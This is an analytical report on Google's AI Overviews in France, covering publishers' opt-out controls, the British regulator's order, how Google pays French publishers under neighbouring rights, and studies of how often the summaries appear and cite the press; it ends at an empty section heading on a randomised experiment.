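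A newspaper that wants to stay in Search but avoid both the summaries and future training needs two of these controls, the opt-out and Google-Extended.

Publishers can use nosnippet to keep a page out of the AI features without removing it from Search, as the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) points out. But a newspaper that does this would appear in ordinary results as a bare headline, which gives readers less reason to click. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* slightly overstates the problem when it claims that, until this year, nobody could keep a page out of the AI features without removing it from Search.

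### Which French publishers had the control at launch?

Google began testing the control on 3 June with some British sites. By 9 July it had appeared on some sites outside Britain, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* (2026). When AI Overviews launched in France on 22 July, Google was still offering the control only to "a subset" of website owners. Neither Google nor any French publisher has said publicly which French sites were among them.

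Every French site has had access since 31 August, when Google completed the worldwide release, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reported the next day. So for up to 40 days after the launch, some publishers were in the summaries by default and could opt out only with the older, cruder controls. Google had promised publishers a choice in its June letter, but it gave these publishers that choice late.

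Publishers could at least have read the rules in advance. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026) described a detailed help page in June, although PPC Land dates Google's documentation to 20 July.

### The British order behind it

Google developed the control under pressure from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. In February 2026 a senior Google executive told a London conference that letting publishers leave AI Overviews while staying in Search would be a huge engineering project, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* (2026). In March Google announced it was working on such a control, and it began the test the day the CMA issued its order.

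The order of 3 June rests on an earlier CMA decision that Google has "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the regulator to set rules for its conduct. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI and to explain clearly how it uses that content. Google must also credit publishers with clear links and let them refuse "fine-tuning", the further training that adapts a finished model, according to SCL's *CMA imposes new conduct requirement on Google Search under the DMCC Act*. TechHelp's *The UK just set legal limits on how Google runs search* (2026) explains that Google may not penalise a site in ordinary results for opting out.

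Most of these obligations had a deadline of 3 December 2026, but Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers exclude individual pages. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* (2026) reports that Google told the CMA page-level exclusion was feasible but would take nine months.

The December obligations took effect on schedule, according to *Google yayıncıların trafiğini eritiyor!*, published that day in the Turkish daily Takvim. Two days earlier, Google had started to supply figures on clicks from its AI features, one of the order's requirements. Digiday's *Media Briefing* noted that some publishers still lacked full access to those figures on 3 December.

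The British rules do not bind Google in France, because they cover only AI features shown to users in the United Kingdom. Google chose to offer the control and the click figures worldwide. If it withdrew them in France, or demoted French sites that opted out, French publishers could not rely on the CMA's order and would have to turn to French or European law, including the 2022 commitments. The March deadline for page-level control does not apply in France either, though Google has extended the earlier British measures to other countries and may do so again.

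### Why leaving alone achieves little

On launch day, an unnamed French publisher told Journal du Net, "If we exclude ourselves, we lose on every front."

Suppose only newspapers A and B report that a local factory will close, and 1,000 people search for the news. Without a summary, each paper gets 200 clicks. With a summary that cites both, each gets 120 clicks on its ordinary link and 20 on its citation, for a total of 140. These figures are invented, though a 2% click-through rate on citations is within the range of early measurements.

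If A opts out, Google can still write the summary from B's article, and readers still get their answer at the top of the page. A keeps its 120 ordinary clicks but loses the 20 from its citation. B might pick up ten of those. A also gives up any payment Google makes for citations.

| Situation | Clicks for A | Clicks for B |
|---|---|---|
| No summary exists | 200 | 200 |
| Both papers stay in | 140 | 140 |
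| A leaves, B stays | 120 | 150 |
| Both leave, and the summary disappears | 200 | 200 |
| Both leave, but other sites supply the answer | 120 | 120 |

If both papers leave, Google has no article about the factory to draw on, so the summary probably disappears and each paper gets its 200 clicks back. Both then get more traffic than if they had stayed. But neither wants to leave first, because a paper that leaves alone gets the fewest clicks.

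If A were certain that B would leave, A would also gain by leaving, because it would get 200 clicks instead of the 150 it would get as the only source. But if Google paid A more for its citations than the extra 50 clicks are worth, A would do better to stay in, and the two would no longer leave together.

In practice, two newspapers are rarely the only sources. APIG alone represents about 300 titles, and Google can also use broadcasters, public bodies and French-language newspapers in Belgium and Switzerland. Many French sites publish the same Agence France-Presse dispatches. Google warns that after a site leaves, content from other sites "may appear similar to yours". The summary for a crêpe recipe would probably not change even if every newspaper in France left.

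Opting out is most likely to work for exclusive reporting, because Google may have nothing else to summarise. Even then it may not work for long, since other outlets usually write up an important exclusive within hours.

### Has anyone tried it?

Cyrus Shepard, an American search consultant, opted out for 28 days and published the results in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (2026). Citations of Shepard's site disappeared from the AI features within an hour. In Shepard's example search, the site kept first place in the ordinary results. Clicks from the ordinary results did not rise to compensate, and Shepard estimated that the AI features had supplied 21% of the site's clicks from Google.

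Shepard's test supports the part of the example in which only A leaves, but the site is small and covers search marketing, not news. It had 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day, or about five to nine clicks at the estimated click-through rate of 0.9%.

Shepard also found that ordinary results got about 2.3% more clicks while the site appeared in the summaries, perhaps because readers trust a name they see twice. On this site that would be less than one click a day, which could easily be chance. Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that the summaries appeared throughout the test. Shepard could therefore measure what one site loses by leaving the summaries, but not what it would gain if they disappeared.

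### Google's reply and the new click figures

After APIG complained in August, Google told franceinfo that publishers can decide whether to appear in the AI features, Journal du Net reported. Will Hayter, who heads the CMA's work on digital markets, has also played down the complaint that Google includes everyone by default. Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* quotes him as saying Google could in principle comply with either an opt-in or an opt-out.

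The default matters more than Hayter suggests. If Google had to ask permission, each newspaper would start outside the summaries, and Google would have to offer enough to persuade it to join. Stuart Forrest, formerly of the publisher Bauer Media, made this argument in the same article. An opt-in would not solve the whole problem, because a newspaper's rivals would still sign up if it held out. But Google would need to persuade enough newspapers before it could summarise the news.

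Until December, publishers also had to choose without knowing how many readers clicked on their citations, because Google reported only impressions. Dicker told Digiday in November that "everyone is holding off" until the click figures arrived (*As publishers await click data, Google's AI visibility push complicates the opt-out*).

Google began releasing those figures worldwide on 1 December. It said half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI features get a higher click-through rate there than from Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, did not see a higher rate on most of the sites he checked. Another analyst checked ten sites and found an average click-through rate of 2.7% for AI features and 7.1% for ordinary search, according to IBTimes Australia's *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode*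 (2026). Both samples are small.

Google's comparison is also a weak argument for the summaries. If a summary cuts the click-through rate on a site's ordinary links from 20% to 1%, a 2% rate on its citations looks good by comparison, even though the site has lost most of its visitors from those searches. Wilson-Beales notes that the new reports cannot show how much traffic AI has displaced.

A newspaper considering opting out on its own needs to know how many clicks its citations bring, because it would lose those clicks. It does not need to know how much traffic the summaries have displaced, since opting out alone would not bring that traffic back. The new figures give a total for clicks from citations, but they combine AI Overviews with AI Mode and do not list individual searches. Some publishers should still be able to see from them that they would lose very few readers by opting out,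 though they would also give up any payment for citations.

### French titles that have opted out

No French news title is publicly known to have opted out by early December 2026, though one could have done so unnoticed because the setting is in a private account. Snippet limits, by contrast, are visible in a page's public code. The code of the article *"Aperçu IA" de Google* (Guémart, 2026) shows that the media-criticism site Arrêt sur images limits its snippets to 80 characters. That limit shortens the text under the site's links, but it does not show whether the site has used the new control.

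Some publishers' contracts with Google may prevent them from keeping their articles out of the summaries. Tobitt reported in the British trade publication Press Gazette that new deals with Google prevent publishers from opting out (*'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, 2026). Google has not published the contract update it offered in France, so it is unclear whether French publishers that sign it can still opt out.

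Forrest fears that Google will treat low use of the control as proof that publishers are happy with AI search. Low use would be weak evidence of that, because a newspaper that would much prefer no summaries at all still has good reason to stay in them while its rivals do.

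## How does Google propose to pay publishers for the summaries?

Google proposes to pay for the summaries through the neighbouring-right licences it already has with French publishers. Each time a summary cites a publication and links to its site, Google counts one impression, and the publication's payment depends on its total impressions. Neither Google nor any publisher has made the price public.

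### Who has a licence, and what does it earn them?

Google says it has signed more than 500 neighbouring-right agreements in France, covering nearly 450 publications and 280 publishers and agencies, according to Laugier's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission de la culture* (2026). It has deals with APIG and the rights society DVP, and in 2025 it renewed one with a federation of press agencies, covering 77 of the federation's members.

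The best published figures on payment come from DVP, which collected €21.4 million in 2025 and €56.3 million in total from 2023 to 2025. Laugier does not separate Google's payments from those of other platforms, and the total excludes large dailies such as Le Monde. Google says its own contribution roughly equals the French state's annual direct aid to the press, but does not give a figure.

Publishers call the payments modest compared with the advertising they have lost. French press advertising fell by 6.4% in 2025, to €1.6 billion, a loss of about €110 million. That is five times what DVP collected, although DVP represents only a little over half of the market.

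### How Google calculated the payment before the summaries

The Autorité de la concurrence described Google's method in its March 2024 decision imposing the €250 million fine, but blacked out most of the rates and totals. The decision still shows how Google calculated the single sum it divided among French titles.

For Search, Google calculated the press's portion of advertising revenue in a 1% sample of its French traffic, then scaled it up to cover all traffic. It counted a result at the bottom of a page as much as one at the top. The percentage Google then applied remains secret. To justify it, Google cited rates of 1% to 10% that it found for other uses of creative work. Private radio stations, for example, pay 4% to 7% for playing recorded music.

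In 2023 Google agreed to report to publishers any headlines it showed without an extract, small image or video, but not to pay for them.

Discover did not yet earn advertising revenue in France, so Google estimated its value from comparable countries. It valued Google News, which earned no advertising revenue anywhere, as a percentage of the Discover figure.

Google then added the amount for indirect revenue that the Autorité criticised as too small. It came to less than 1% of Google's search advertising revenue in France in 2022. On average, visits in which people also opened Discover or Google News earned Google 50% to 60% more than other visits. The Autorité saw this as consistent with its view that press content brings in substantial extra revenue. The difference may instead arise because heavy users of Google open more of its services.

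To settle the case in December 2023, Google promised to raise the indirect amount at least to the level of direct revenue from Search. It also offered two other changes that matter for the summaries:

- It would divide the money using its own impression counts. Until then it had used estimates of each site's visits from search engines, which it took from SimilarWeb, a traffic-measurement service. Publishers with existing agreements would switch at renewal.
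- It would count press content on services other than Search, Discover and Google News. If a service carried advertising, its impressions would enter the direct calculation. If not, Google would include any benefit in the indirect amount.

In the Autorité's example of a results page that earns €1, the press's portion was €0.30. At a hypothetical rate of 5%, Google would owe 1.5 cents for direct revenue. If the indirect amount were the same, Google would owe 3 cents in total for the three results.

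Five months before it launched AI Overviews in the United States, Google offered to count other services in its payments to publishers. It therefore already had a way to include a new product without negotiating a separate price for it.

### What changes with the summaries

Under the terms that Journal du Net reported in July 2026, Google will count AI impressions separately from ordinary search impressions but will base payment on the two combined.

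Google would pay a publisher only when a summary links to its work. If a summary about a factory closure uses reports from three newspapers and links to two of them, the third would earn nothing. A linked newspaper would get one impression whether it supplied the whole story or only a date.

A newspaper that uses the nosnippet instruction to avoid the summaries could also lose payment for its ordinary links. If a link has no image or video beside it, only the headline remains, and a headline alone earned nothing under the method Google described in 2023. A newspaper that uses the opt-out control instead should lose only the payment for citations.

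Google had been less willing to pay in Britain. In January 2026 its head of copyright policy, Roxanne Carter, told British lawmakers that Google would pay for access to some content but not for training on the open web. Digiday's *The Rundown* reported that Google was still unwilling to treat AI Overviews as a use of journalism it must pay for. Carter did distinguish AI answers with a brand or link, which might attract copyright, from answers with neither. Google's payment rule in France is based on the same distinction.

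*La première tentative de Google de rémunérer les sites web* summarises reporting by The Information that Google is also testing a different method with roughly a hundred online publishers. Each publisher's payment depends on how much its pages add to the answers in the Gemini chatbot and in Google's two AI search features. One publisher earned more than $1 million in a year, but for several small and medium-sized sites the payments came to less than 0.1% of advertising revenue. A digital strategy adviser said the pilot pays nothing when Google uses a page only to check facts or supply links afterwards. Under the French rule, such a link would count as a full impression.

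In a 2023 contract that the Autorité de la concurrence quotes, Google recalculates the Search payment each January from the previous calendar year's advertising revenue. If the updated contracts keep that timetable, summaries shown between July and December 2026 will first affect French publishers' payments for 2027.

### The figures Google must supply

A publisher needs data to judge whether an offer is fair. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Annexe 1* (2026), in force since 31 March, lists 22 items that Google must give each publisher or agency that asks to negotiate. In the table, "press content" means the text, photos and videos that the neighbouring right covers.

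| Items | What Google must supply for France |
|---|---|
| 1 | The publisher's monthly impressions and click-through rate in Search, with its impressions also as a share of the online press's and of all Search impressions |
| 2–3 | The estimated share of searches related to news, and the share that bring up the "À la Une" row of top stories |
| 4 | The share of searches that show any press content, overall and in each tab |
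| 5–6 | Press content's share of all clicks and of all impressions in Search |
| 7–9 | The publisher's impressions and click-through rate in Google News, and press content's share of clicks and impressions there |
| 10–12 | The same figures for Discover |
| 13–14 | Monthly Search advertising revenue associated with press content, for all publishers and for this one |
| 15 | Search advertising revenue from up to six later searches in the same visit |
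| 16–17 | Monthly Discover advertising revenue associated with press content, for all publishers and for this one |
| 18–19 | Explanations of the user data Google collects when it displays press content, and of how its algorithms come to show that content |
| 20–22 | Revenue from advertisements Google serves on the publisher's own site, Google's net share of it, and the part of that share that comes from visitors sent by Google's search engine |

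The list took effect almost four months before the French launch, and none of its 22 items mentions AI Overviews, AI Mode or Gemini. The Search figures cover the All, News, Images and Videos tabs. AI Overviews appear in the All tab, so Google may have to include their citations in the total, though it would not have to report them separately. AI Mode has its own tab, which the figures don't cover.

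The advertising figures have the same limitation. A publisher can learn how much Search revenue Google associates with its articles, but not how much of it comes from pages with a summary. Google promised separate figures for AI impressions in its June letter, but the annex does not include that promise.

Google and the monitoring trustee must review the list every year. Amendments take effect on 1 February of the following year, or on a later date that the Autorité approves, so Google could have to supply AI figures under the commitments from early 2027.

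### Would fewer clicks mean a smaller payment?

Some accounts predict that the summaries will reduce neighbouring-right payments as well as traffic. sylvaindeaure writes that the payments depend partly on publishers' audiences, so if the summaries take away clicks, they also reduce the compensation for those lost clicks. Journal du Net's *Google lance AI Overviews en France sans concertation* makes the same connection. Neither explains how the calculation would lead to that result.

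They may have been thinking of the older method, under which Google divided the money by search visits. Even then, a newspaper's payment depended on its share of the visits, not the number. Two newspapers with 60,000 and 40,000 visits would split their money 60–40. If both lost a fifth of their visits, they would have 48,000 and 32,000, and the split would still be 60–40. If the first lost 40% and the second only 10%, each would have 36,000 and they would split the money equally. The first newspaper's payment would fall by a sixth and the second's would rise by a quarter, while the total stayed the same.

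The Autorité de la concurrence objected to this method because a site's audience does not show how much Google uses its articles. Google renewed its collective agreements with APIG and DVP after promising to replace visits with impressions, so most licensed titles should now be on the new method. However, their contracts are confidential, and a few may still use the old method.

When publishers are paid by impressions, a drop in clicks like the one in the crêpe recipe example does not directly reduce their payment. Each citation in a summary also counts as an impression.

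A newspaper's payment could still fall for other reasons. AI Mode replaces the ordinary results page, so the newspaper loses the impressions it would have had there unless the AI answer cites it. Google might also earn less advertising revenue from pages with summaries, which would leave less to share with publishers.

Clicks also affect Google's revenue in one way, because Google earns a commission on advertisements it serves on publishers' own sites, and fewer visitors from Search mean less commission. The Paris Court of Appeal counted that commission as part of the revenue Google earns from displaying press content. But in the method the Autorité examined in 2023, Google used a flat amount for indirect revenue and did not use the commission to calculate it, so the effect on payments to publishers would probably be small.

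The Autorité said in 2024 that it would make sure Google could objectively justify any fall in payments for Search. This warning concerned a proposal to give less weight to results lower on the page, which Google said would greatly reduce payments because press results often appear near the bottom, but it could also apply to a fall caused by the summaries.

### Do more impressions bring in more money?

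If the total is fixed for the year, extra impressions only change how the press divides it. The figures below are invented.

| | Newspaper A | Newspaper B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions before | 600,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Payment before | €60,000 | €40,000 | €100,000 |
| Impressions with summaries | 800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Payment with summaries | €40,000 | €60,000 | €100,000 |

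Newspaper A's impressions have risen by a third, but its payment has fallen by a third because the summaries now cite B much more often. If both newspapers had doubled their impressions, neither would have earned more.

Public accounts of the 2026 offer do not make clear whether Google will divide a single total among publishers or pay a set amount per impression. A shared total seems more likely, because Google calculated its earlier offers that way and kept that structure in the changes it proposed in 2023. The total could change from year to year because it depends on advertising revenue.

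Whether the summaries increase the total may depend on how Google treats the links inside them. In the Autorité's example, the press has three of the ten unpaid results on a page that earns €1, so its portion is €0.30. If Google adds five citations and still divides revenue equally among all the unpaid links, the press's portion drops to €0.20 (three links out of 15) if none of the five is from the press, and rises to about €0.47 (seven out of 15) if four of them are.

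On that page, the press gains only if it receives more than 30% of the citations, which was its share of the ordinary results. Google has not said publicly whether it will divide the revenue this way.

### How much would make up for the lost visits?

A publisher can calculate the extra payment it needs by multiplying the number of visits it loses by what each visit is worth. For example, if 1,000 impressions bring a newspaper 50 visits before the summaries and 30 afterwards, and each visit earns it €0.02, it would need an extra €0.40 per 1,000 impressions.

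Its income from those visits falls from €1.00 to €0.60, so Google's payment must rise by €0.40 per 1,000 impressions for the newspaper to break even. If the summaries cite the newspaper 250 times during the same searches, Google would have to pay an extra €1.60 per 1,000 citations.

The result depends heavily on the value of a visit. A newspaper that gains many subscribers from search might earn €0.05 a visit, and would need €1.00. If Google is right that the remaining visits are more valuable, the newspaper would need less. But without extra payment, each of the 30 remaining visits would have to earn about 3.3 cents, two-thirds more than before, to make up for the loss.

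Google's pilot pays some sites far less than this. In the example, 0.1% of the newspaper's original €1.00 would be a tenth of a cent. The French method is different and may pay much more, but it would have to pay 400 times as much to cover the loss.

Dividing the same total differently could not compensate every newspaper. If all of them lost visits at this rate, the total would have to grow by €0.40 for every 1,000 impressions the press had before.

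### Is there a dedicated payment for AI?

Google and APIG disagree about whether the offer includes real payment for the summaries. Journal du Net reported that Google said in August it had updated its method to take proper account of press content in the AI features. APIG said in the complaint it had just announced that Google was using press content in new ways "sans autorisation préalable ni rémunération dédiée" (without prior authorisation or dedicated remuneration), as quoted in Journal du Net's *L'Alliance de la presse d'information générale saisit l'Autorité de la concurrence*.

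Both statements can be true, because Google counts AI citations but adds them to an existing formula, while APIG wants a negotiated payment that reflects the value its members' articles help create in the AI services. A publisher could receive a report showing 200,000 AI impressions and still find no extra money for them in its annual payment.

Google's 2022 commitments give APIG some support. If a publisher asks to include a new product in its negotiations, Google must negotiate and pay for the existing uses separately. APIG could argue that AI Overviews and AI Mode are new products and need their own price. Google could reply that both are part of Search, though that is harder to argue for AI Mode, which replaces the ordinary results page.

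Google signs separate AI deals elsewhere. In October 2026, CNN announced a multiyear agreement under which Google pays for additional rights to use CNN's journalism in experimental AI features, according to TheWrap's *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google*. CNN did not disclose the price or say which products the deal covers. The deal shows that Google can put a price on AI uses when it wants rights it does not already have, but not that it owes French publishers a separate payment for AI Overviews.

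To settle the disagreement over money, a publisher would need to know how much, if at all, the summaries raised the total Google pays the French press. If they did not raise it, APIG would be right in practice that the press receives nothing extra for them, even if Google counts every citation. Publishers that reject Google's figure can ask an arbitral tribunal to set the price, and a law adopted on 19 November will also let Arcom set it when talks fail, as Bouhadjera reported in *Google face à la presse* (2026).

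## How often do the summaries appear, and how much do they cite the press?

Under Google's offer, a newspaper earns money from the summaries only when they link to it, so its payment depends on how often summaries appear and how many of their links go to the press. Three groups of search specialists studied the French summaries in August 2026 and found them on 53% to 82% of the queries they tested. Two of the groups counted press citations separately, and both found that the press received fewer than one citation in seven.

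### Three counts from August

The largest study comes from SE Ranking, which sells search-tracking software. On 7 and 8 August it checked 100,000 search terms, 5,000 in each of 20 topics. *AI Overviews just launched in France* (Deda, 2026) reports that 52.63% of the terms brought up a summary. About a third of those summaries were not at the top of the page.

The consultancy Converteo and the software company Qwairy ran 736 shopping queries about products and services once a day from 13 to 23 August, according to Journal du Net's *Youtube, Facebook & Reddit* (2026). The Black Room, a collective of four search consultants, ran the test most relevant to the publishers' concerns. It tested queries about recent news and "entities", such as people and political parties, on mobile on 9 August, according to BDM's *AI Overviews* (2026).

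| Study | Queries tested | Share with a summary | Press share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE Ranking | 100,000 keywords in 20 topics | 52.63% | No total for the press |
| The Black Room | 25,000 news and entity queries | 55% | Under 14% |
| Converteo and Qwairy | 736 consumer queries | 82% | 9.9% |

All three groups sell services to companies that want to be visible in search, so high rates are good for their business. That is a reason to check which queries they chose before quoting their headline figures.

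SE Ranking found that summaries appear at rates ranging from 87.1% for business to 20% for food and drink. Deda lists only the seven highest topics and the three lowest. News and politics is in neither list, so its rate must be between 33.58% and 63.66%.

France also started at a higher rate than its neighbours. In the first month after the 2025 launches, SE Ranking found summaries for 27.86% of keywords in Germany and 33.23% in Spain. Those rates have since risen to about 53% and 56%, so summaries seem to have appeared in France from the start about as often as they now do elsewhere in Europe.

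### Why the rates differ so much

Each study counts a query once, however often people search for it, so none of the three rates is the share of French searches that bring up a summary.

The share of keywords that bring up a summary can be much higher than the share of searches that do, because people search for some keywords far more often than others. For example, nine rare questions might each get 100 searches a month and all bring up a summary, while the name of a popular website gets 9,100 searches and brings up none. Summaries would then appear for 90% of the keywords but only 9% of the searches (900 of 10,000). The marketing agency Seer Interactive found a similar gap in a real set of keywords, where summaries appeared on 85% of the keywords but the rate fell to 16.24% after weighting by search volume.

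The gap arises because popular searches trigger fewer summaries. In SE Ranking's French data, the rate was 64.62% for keywords with at most ten searches a month and 31.69% for those with more than 1,000. The Black Room found a steeper drop, from 58% below 5,000 monthly searches to 8.4% above 50,000. For the most popular queries, Google tends to show fact boxes, news results or sports scores instead. Longer queries also trigger more summaries. In its data, SE Ranking found that the rate rose from 41.59% for two-word queries to 71.32% for nine-word queries, probably because long queries are often questions that need an explanation.

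Rare queries make up 93% of The Black Room's set, and BDM warns against applying its 55% to all searches in France.

The choice of topics also affects the results. SE Ranking gave every topic the same number of keywords, so relationships count as much as news and politics, regardless of how often people search for each. Converteo and Qwairy chose questions that shoppers ask, and more than half of those that triggered a summary came from people comparing offers. Their 82% is normal for this kind of query. Position Zéro's *AI Overviews* (2026) reports rates above 80% in two American studies of brand searches and commercial keywords.

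Converteo and Qwairy also checked each query on 11 days. If they counted a query as soon as a summary appeared on any of those days, their rate would be higher than a single check would have found. At least one source or the order of the sources changed between sessions in 92.7% of cases, so a publisher that looks itself up once learns little about how often Google cites it.

A better measure would use the searches people actually make. The audience-measurement company Comscore did this for desktop computers in the United States and found summaries on 39.4% of Google searches in June 2026, up from 25.8% in July 2025, according to Position Zéro's *AI Overviews atteint 39,4 % des recherches Google aux USA* (2026). These figures leave out phones, and French habits may differ, but they suggest that the share of real searches with a summary in France could be well below any of the three August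 rates.

### Do the summaries appear on news?

Before the launch, Sébastien Missoffe, the head of Google France, told Ouest-France that the summaries "apparaissent peu" (appear little) on news queries. He said Google continues to show different outlets' points of view for those queries (quoted in KultureGeek, 2026).

APIG has made a similar observation since the launch. Florent Rimbert, who oversees its digital development, said the summaries mostly appear on evergreen questions and that Google remains cautious about breaking news, according to Search Engine Journal's *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven’t Hurt Its Audience So Far* (2026). Rimbert was relying on early feedback from publishers. But APIG had just filed a complaint against Google and had no obvious reason to help its case, so its agreement with Google makes the observation somewhat more credible.

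The Black Room found a similar pattern. Summaries appeared on 21% of its queries about older news, compared with 60% of its queries about entities.

The best figures for breaking news come from outside France. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* reports that NewzDash, which tracks news in search results, found summaries on 5.38% of queries about breaking news and major headlines, 14.40% for national news and 60.51% for health. French-speaking Switzerland is a closer comparison because it shares France's language and many of its news sites. News Dashboard's *French-Speaking Switzerland in Google News* reports summaries on about 5% of results pages for top stories, 9.13% for world news and 13.72% for national news from January to November 2025.

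The Swiss data also show that, within a single news category, how often summaries appear varies with the wording of the query. Among business terms, "salaires" (wages) produced a summary 90.84% of the time and "droits de douane" (customs duties) only 14.53%, in a year when tariffs were constantly in the news. Google seems to summarise when a term needs explaining and to show articles when it relates to a current event. In March 2026, the search consultancy Define Media Group found that "iran war" produced a row of top stories and no summary, according to MediaPost.

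This helps to explain why SE Ranking's rate for news and politics is at least 33.58%. Among the summaries in that topic, 28.75% cited the European Union's website and 21.18% cited the National Assembly's. Those sources are more to be expected for questions such as "how does a vote of no confidence work?" than for "no confidence vote result". Google's statement therefore seems right about the day's events but would be wrong if applied to politics in general.

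Newspapers can't rely on this remaining true. Google said in May 2025 that the summaries did not appear for hard news, but Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* later reported that they were starting to do so more often. Missoffe was describing how the product behaved, and in the remarks quoted from the interview he did not commit Google to keeping it that way.

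### How many citations go to the press?

In their launch-day statement, GESTE, Spiil and the CPA said that the summaries draw "massivement" (heavily) on editorial content, which they called the "carburant" (fuel) of Google's answers. The citation counts do not support this claim if it means that journalism is the main source.

Converteo and Qwairy analysed 12,019 citations in France. Commercial sites, such as brands, online shops and price comparison services, received 57.2%, the media 9.9% and social networks 9.5%. In the American part of the study, the media received 12.6%. Journal du Net names Ouest-France, in ninth place, as the only French media outlet among the ten most cited sources. The same list includes Que Choisir, which is also the name of a consumer magazine, so the media's share depends partly on how the researchers defined media.

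A low share is less surprising for shopping than it would be for public affairs. But newspapers publish many buying guides, and Maxime Vivos of Converteo had expected product tests and comparisons to appear more often.

The Black Room's queries should have favoured the press much more. Summaries appeared on 55% of them, and 40% of those summaries cited at least one title from the list kept by ACPM, the body that certifies French press audiences. So 22% of all the queries produced a summary that cited the press. A second sample of 3,000 queries gave almost the same results. Yet Wikipedia received 14% of all citations, more than all French press titles combined.

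The 40% and the figure below 14% are compatible because most summaries have several links. SE Ranking found an average of about seven. If ten summaries have seven links each, and four of the summaries each include one newspaper link, 40% of the summaries cite the press, but only four of the 70 links, or about 6%, go to newspapers. Publishers can therefore accurately quote the 40% figure, while Google can quote the one below 14%.

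Press citations were also spread very unevenly among titles. The celebrity magazine Gala received 18% of them, more than Le Figaro, Le Parisien, Libération and Le Point combined. The type of query probably explains part of this. Summaries about a person cited a press title 41% of the time, compared with 23% for those about a political party, because Google relied on institutional sources instead.

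Le Monde and Radio France were almost absent from the citations, although both rank well in ordinary results. SE Ranking found that 60.46% of the pages cited in summaries were also in the top ten ordinary results for the same query, so a good ranking helps but does not guarantee a citation. A citation count cannot show whether Google passed over these two outlets or whether their own settings limited what it could use.

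SE Ranking's list of the most cited sites is less useful for judging the press as a whole. YouTube leads with 14.33% of citations and appears in just over half of all summaries. No newspaper is in the top ten, but the tenth site has only 0.72% of citations. If 300 newspapers had 0.05% each, the press would have 15% in total, more than YouTube, without any newspaper reaching the top ten.

### What a citation does not measure

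The number of links is a poor measure of how much of an answer came from each source. A four-sentence summary about a mayor's resignation might spend three sentences repeating what a local newspaper uncovered and the fourth giving the mayor's age and party. If one of the summary's seven links goes to the newspaper, the newspaper has 14% of the citations but supplied three-quarters of the text.

The press can also contribute to an answer without receiving a link. According to Position Zéro, Comscore distinguishes between the sites an AI answer uses as sources and those it visibly cites, and not every source is visibly cited. Wikipedia's articles on living people rely heavily on newspaper reports. Broadcasters and newspapers post videos on YouTube and Dailymotion, and a count by website would credit those videos to the platform. Anything a model learned from articles during training also appears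 without a link.

Citations can also exaggerate the press's contribution, since a newspaper may get a link for confirming a single date. The counts are good evidence of who gets visibility from the summaries, but much weaker evidence of whose work the answers depend on, which is what publishers mean when they describe their work as fuel.

Payment, however, depends on the links. If Google still divides a page's advertising revenue equally among all the unpaid links, adding a summary in which around 10% of the citations are to the press would reduce the press's share of revenue from any page where it has more than 10% of the ordinary results.

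The August shares cannot be converted directly into euros, because Google counts impressions and the researchers counted queries. One citation on a popular search could earn a newspaper more than hundreds on rare ones. A link to a newspaper's YouTube video would apparently earn the newspaper nothing, since the reported terms require a link to the publication's own site.

If the summaries mostly avoid breaking news, newspapers should keep most of their visits from people following the day's events. Their recipes, health explanations and buying guides are more at risk of losing visits, and Google has many other sources on those subjects. SE Ranking found that 30.43% of the summaries on food and drink cited Facebook.

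## What did studies from other countries lead publishers to expect?

Around the launch, French publishers quoted figures suggesting they would lose between a third and almost half of their visits from search. The most reliable foreign study, an American experiment, points to a smaller loss. In it, summaries cut clicks by almost 40% on the searches where they appeared, but by only about 15% across all searches. The effect on a newspaper's total audience would be smaller still, because many readers don't come from search.

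### Arcom's 33–38%

When APIG announced its complaint on 11 August, it cited an estimate by Arcom, the broadcasting and digital regulator, for European markets that already had the summaries. The figure was 33% to 38%, but published versions disagree about what it measures:

- PPC Land and Euronews present it as the size of the loss, so the summaries cost publishers 33–38% of their traffic.
- CEPIC's English translation of the statement presents it as a share of the loss, so the summaries caused 33–38% of whatever decline there was.
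- Landauro, writing for Reuters, reports that traffic on the French publishers' own sites has already fallen by that much.

Suppose a newspaper's monthly visits from search fall from 100,000 to 60,000. The summaries would account for 33,000 to 38,000 of the 40,000 lost visits in PPC Land's version, but only 13,200 to 15,200 in CEPIC's. The Reuters version can't be right, because APIG was describing markets that already had the summaries, and France had had them for less than three weeks.

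APIG most likely meant the size of the loss. According to Search Engine Journal, Louis Dreyfus of the Le Monde group, an APIG member, explained that the percentage refers to traffic from Google Search, not total audience.

APIG's statement does not name a study, a method or any countries. *Etude sur le modèle économique de l'information en France* (2026), which PMP Strategy produced for Arcom and the culture ministry, gives a much lower figure: an average loss of 10%, which it attributes to publishers in the United States, and a maximum of 25%. Both numbers probably come from a survey of 19 members of Digital Content Next, an American publishers' association, since heise online's *Data analysis* reports the same maximum for that survey. The association measured visits from Google searches, whereas PMP Strategy refers only to "traffic".

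Two other sets of published numbers match the 33–38% range. Chartbeat, which measures traffic for news sites, found that Google search traffic fell by 33% worldwide and 38% in the United States in the year to November 2025. An April 2026 draft of the American experiment reported 38% fewer clicks and 33% more searches without a click. Chartbeat is the more likely source of the range, because both of its numbers measure a fall in search traffic.

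If Arcom did use Chartbeat's numbers, its estimate is not specific to Europe and includes losses that had nothing to do with AI. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, published Chartbeat's data in a report by Nic Newman. Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge* quotes Newman as writing that it was "not clear how much of this is down to AI overviews".

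### The randomised experiment

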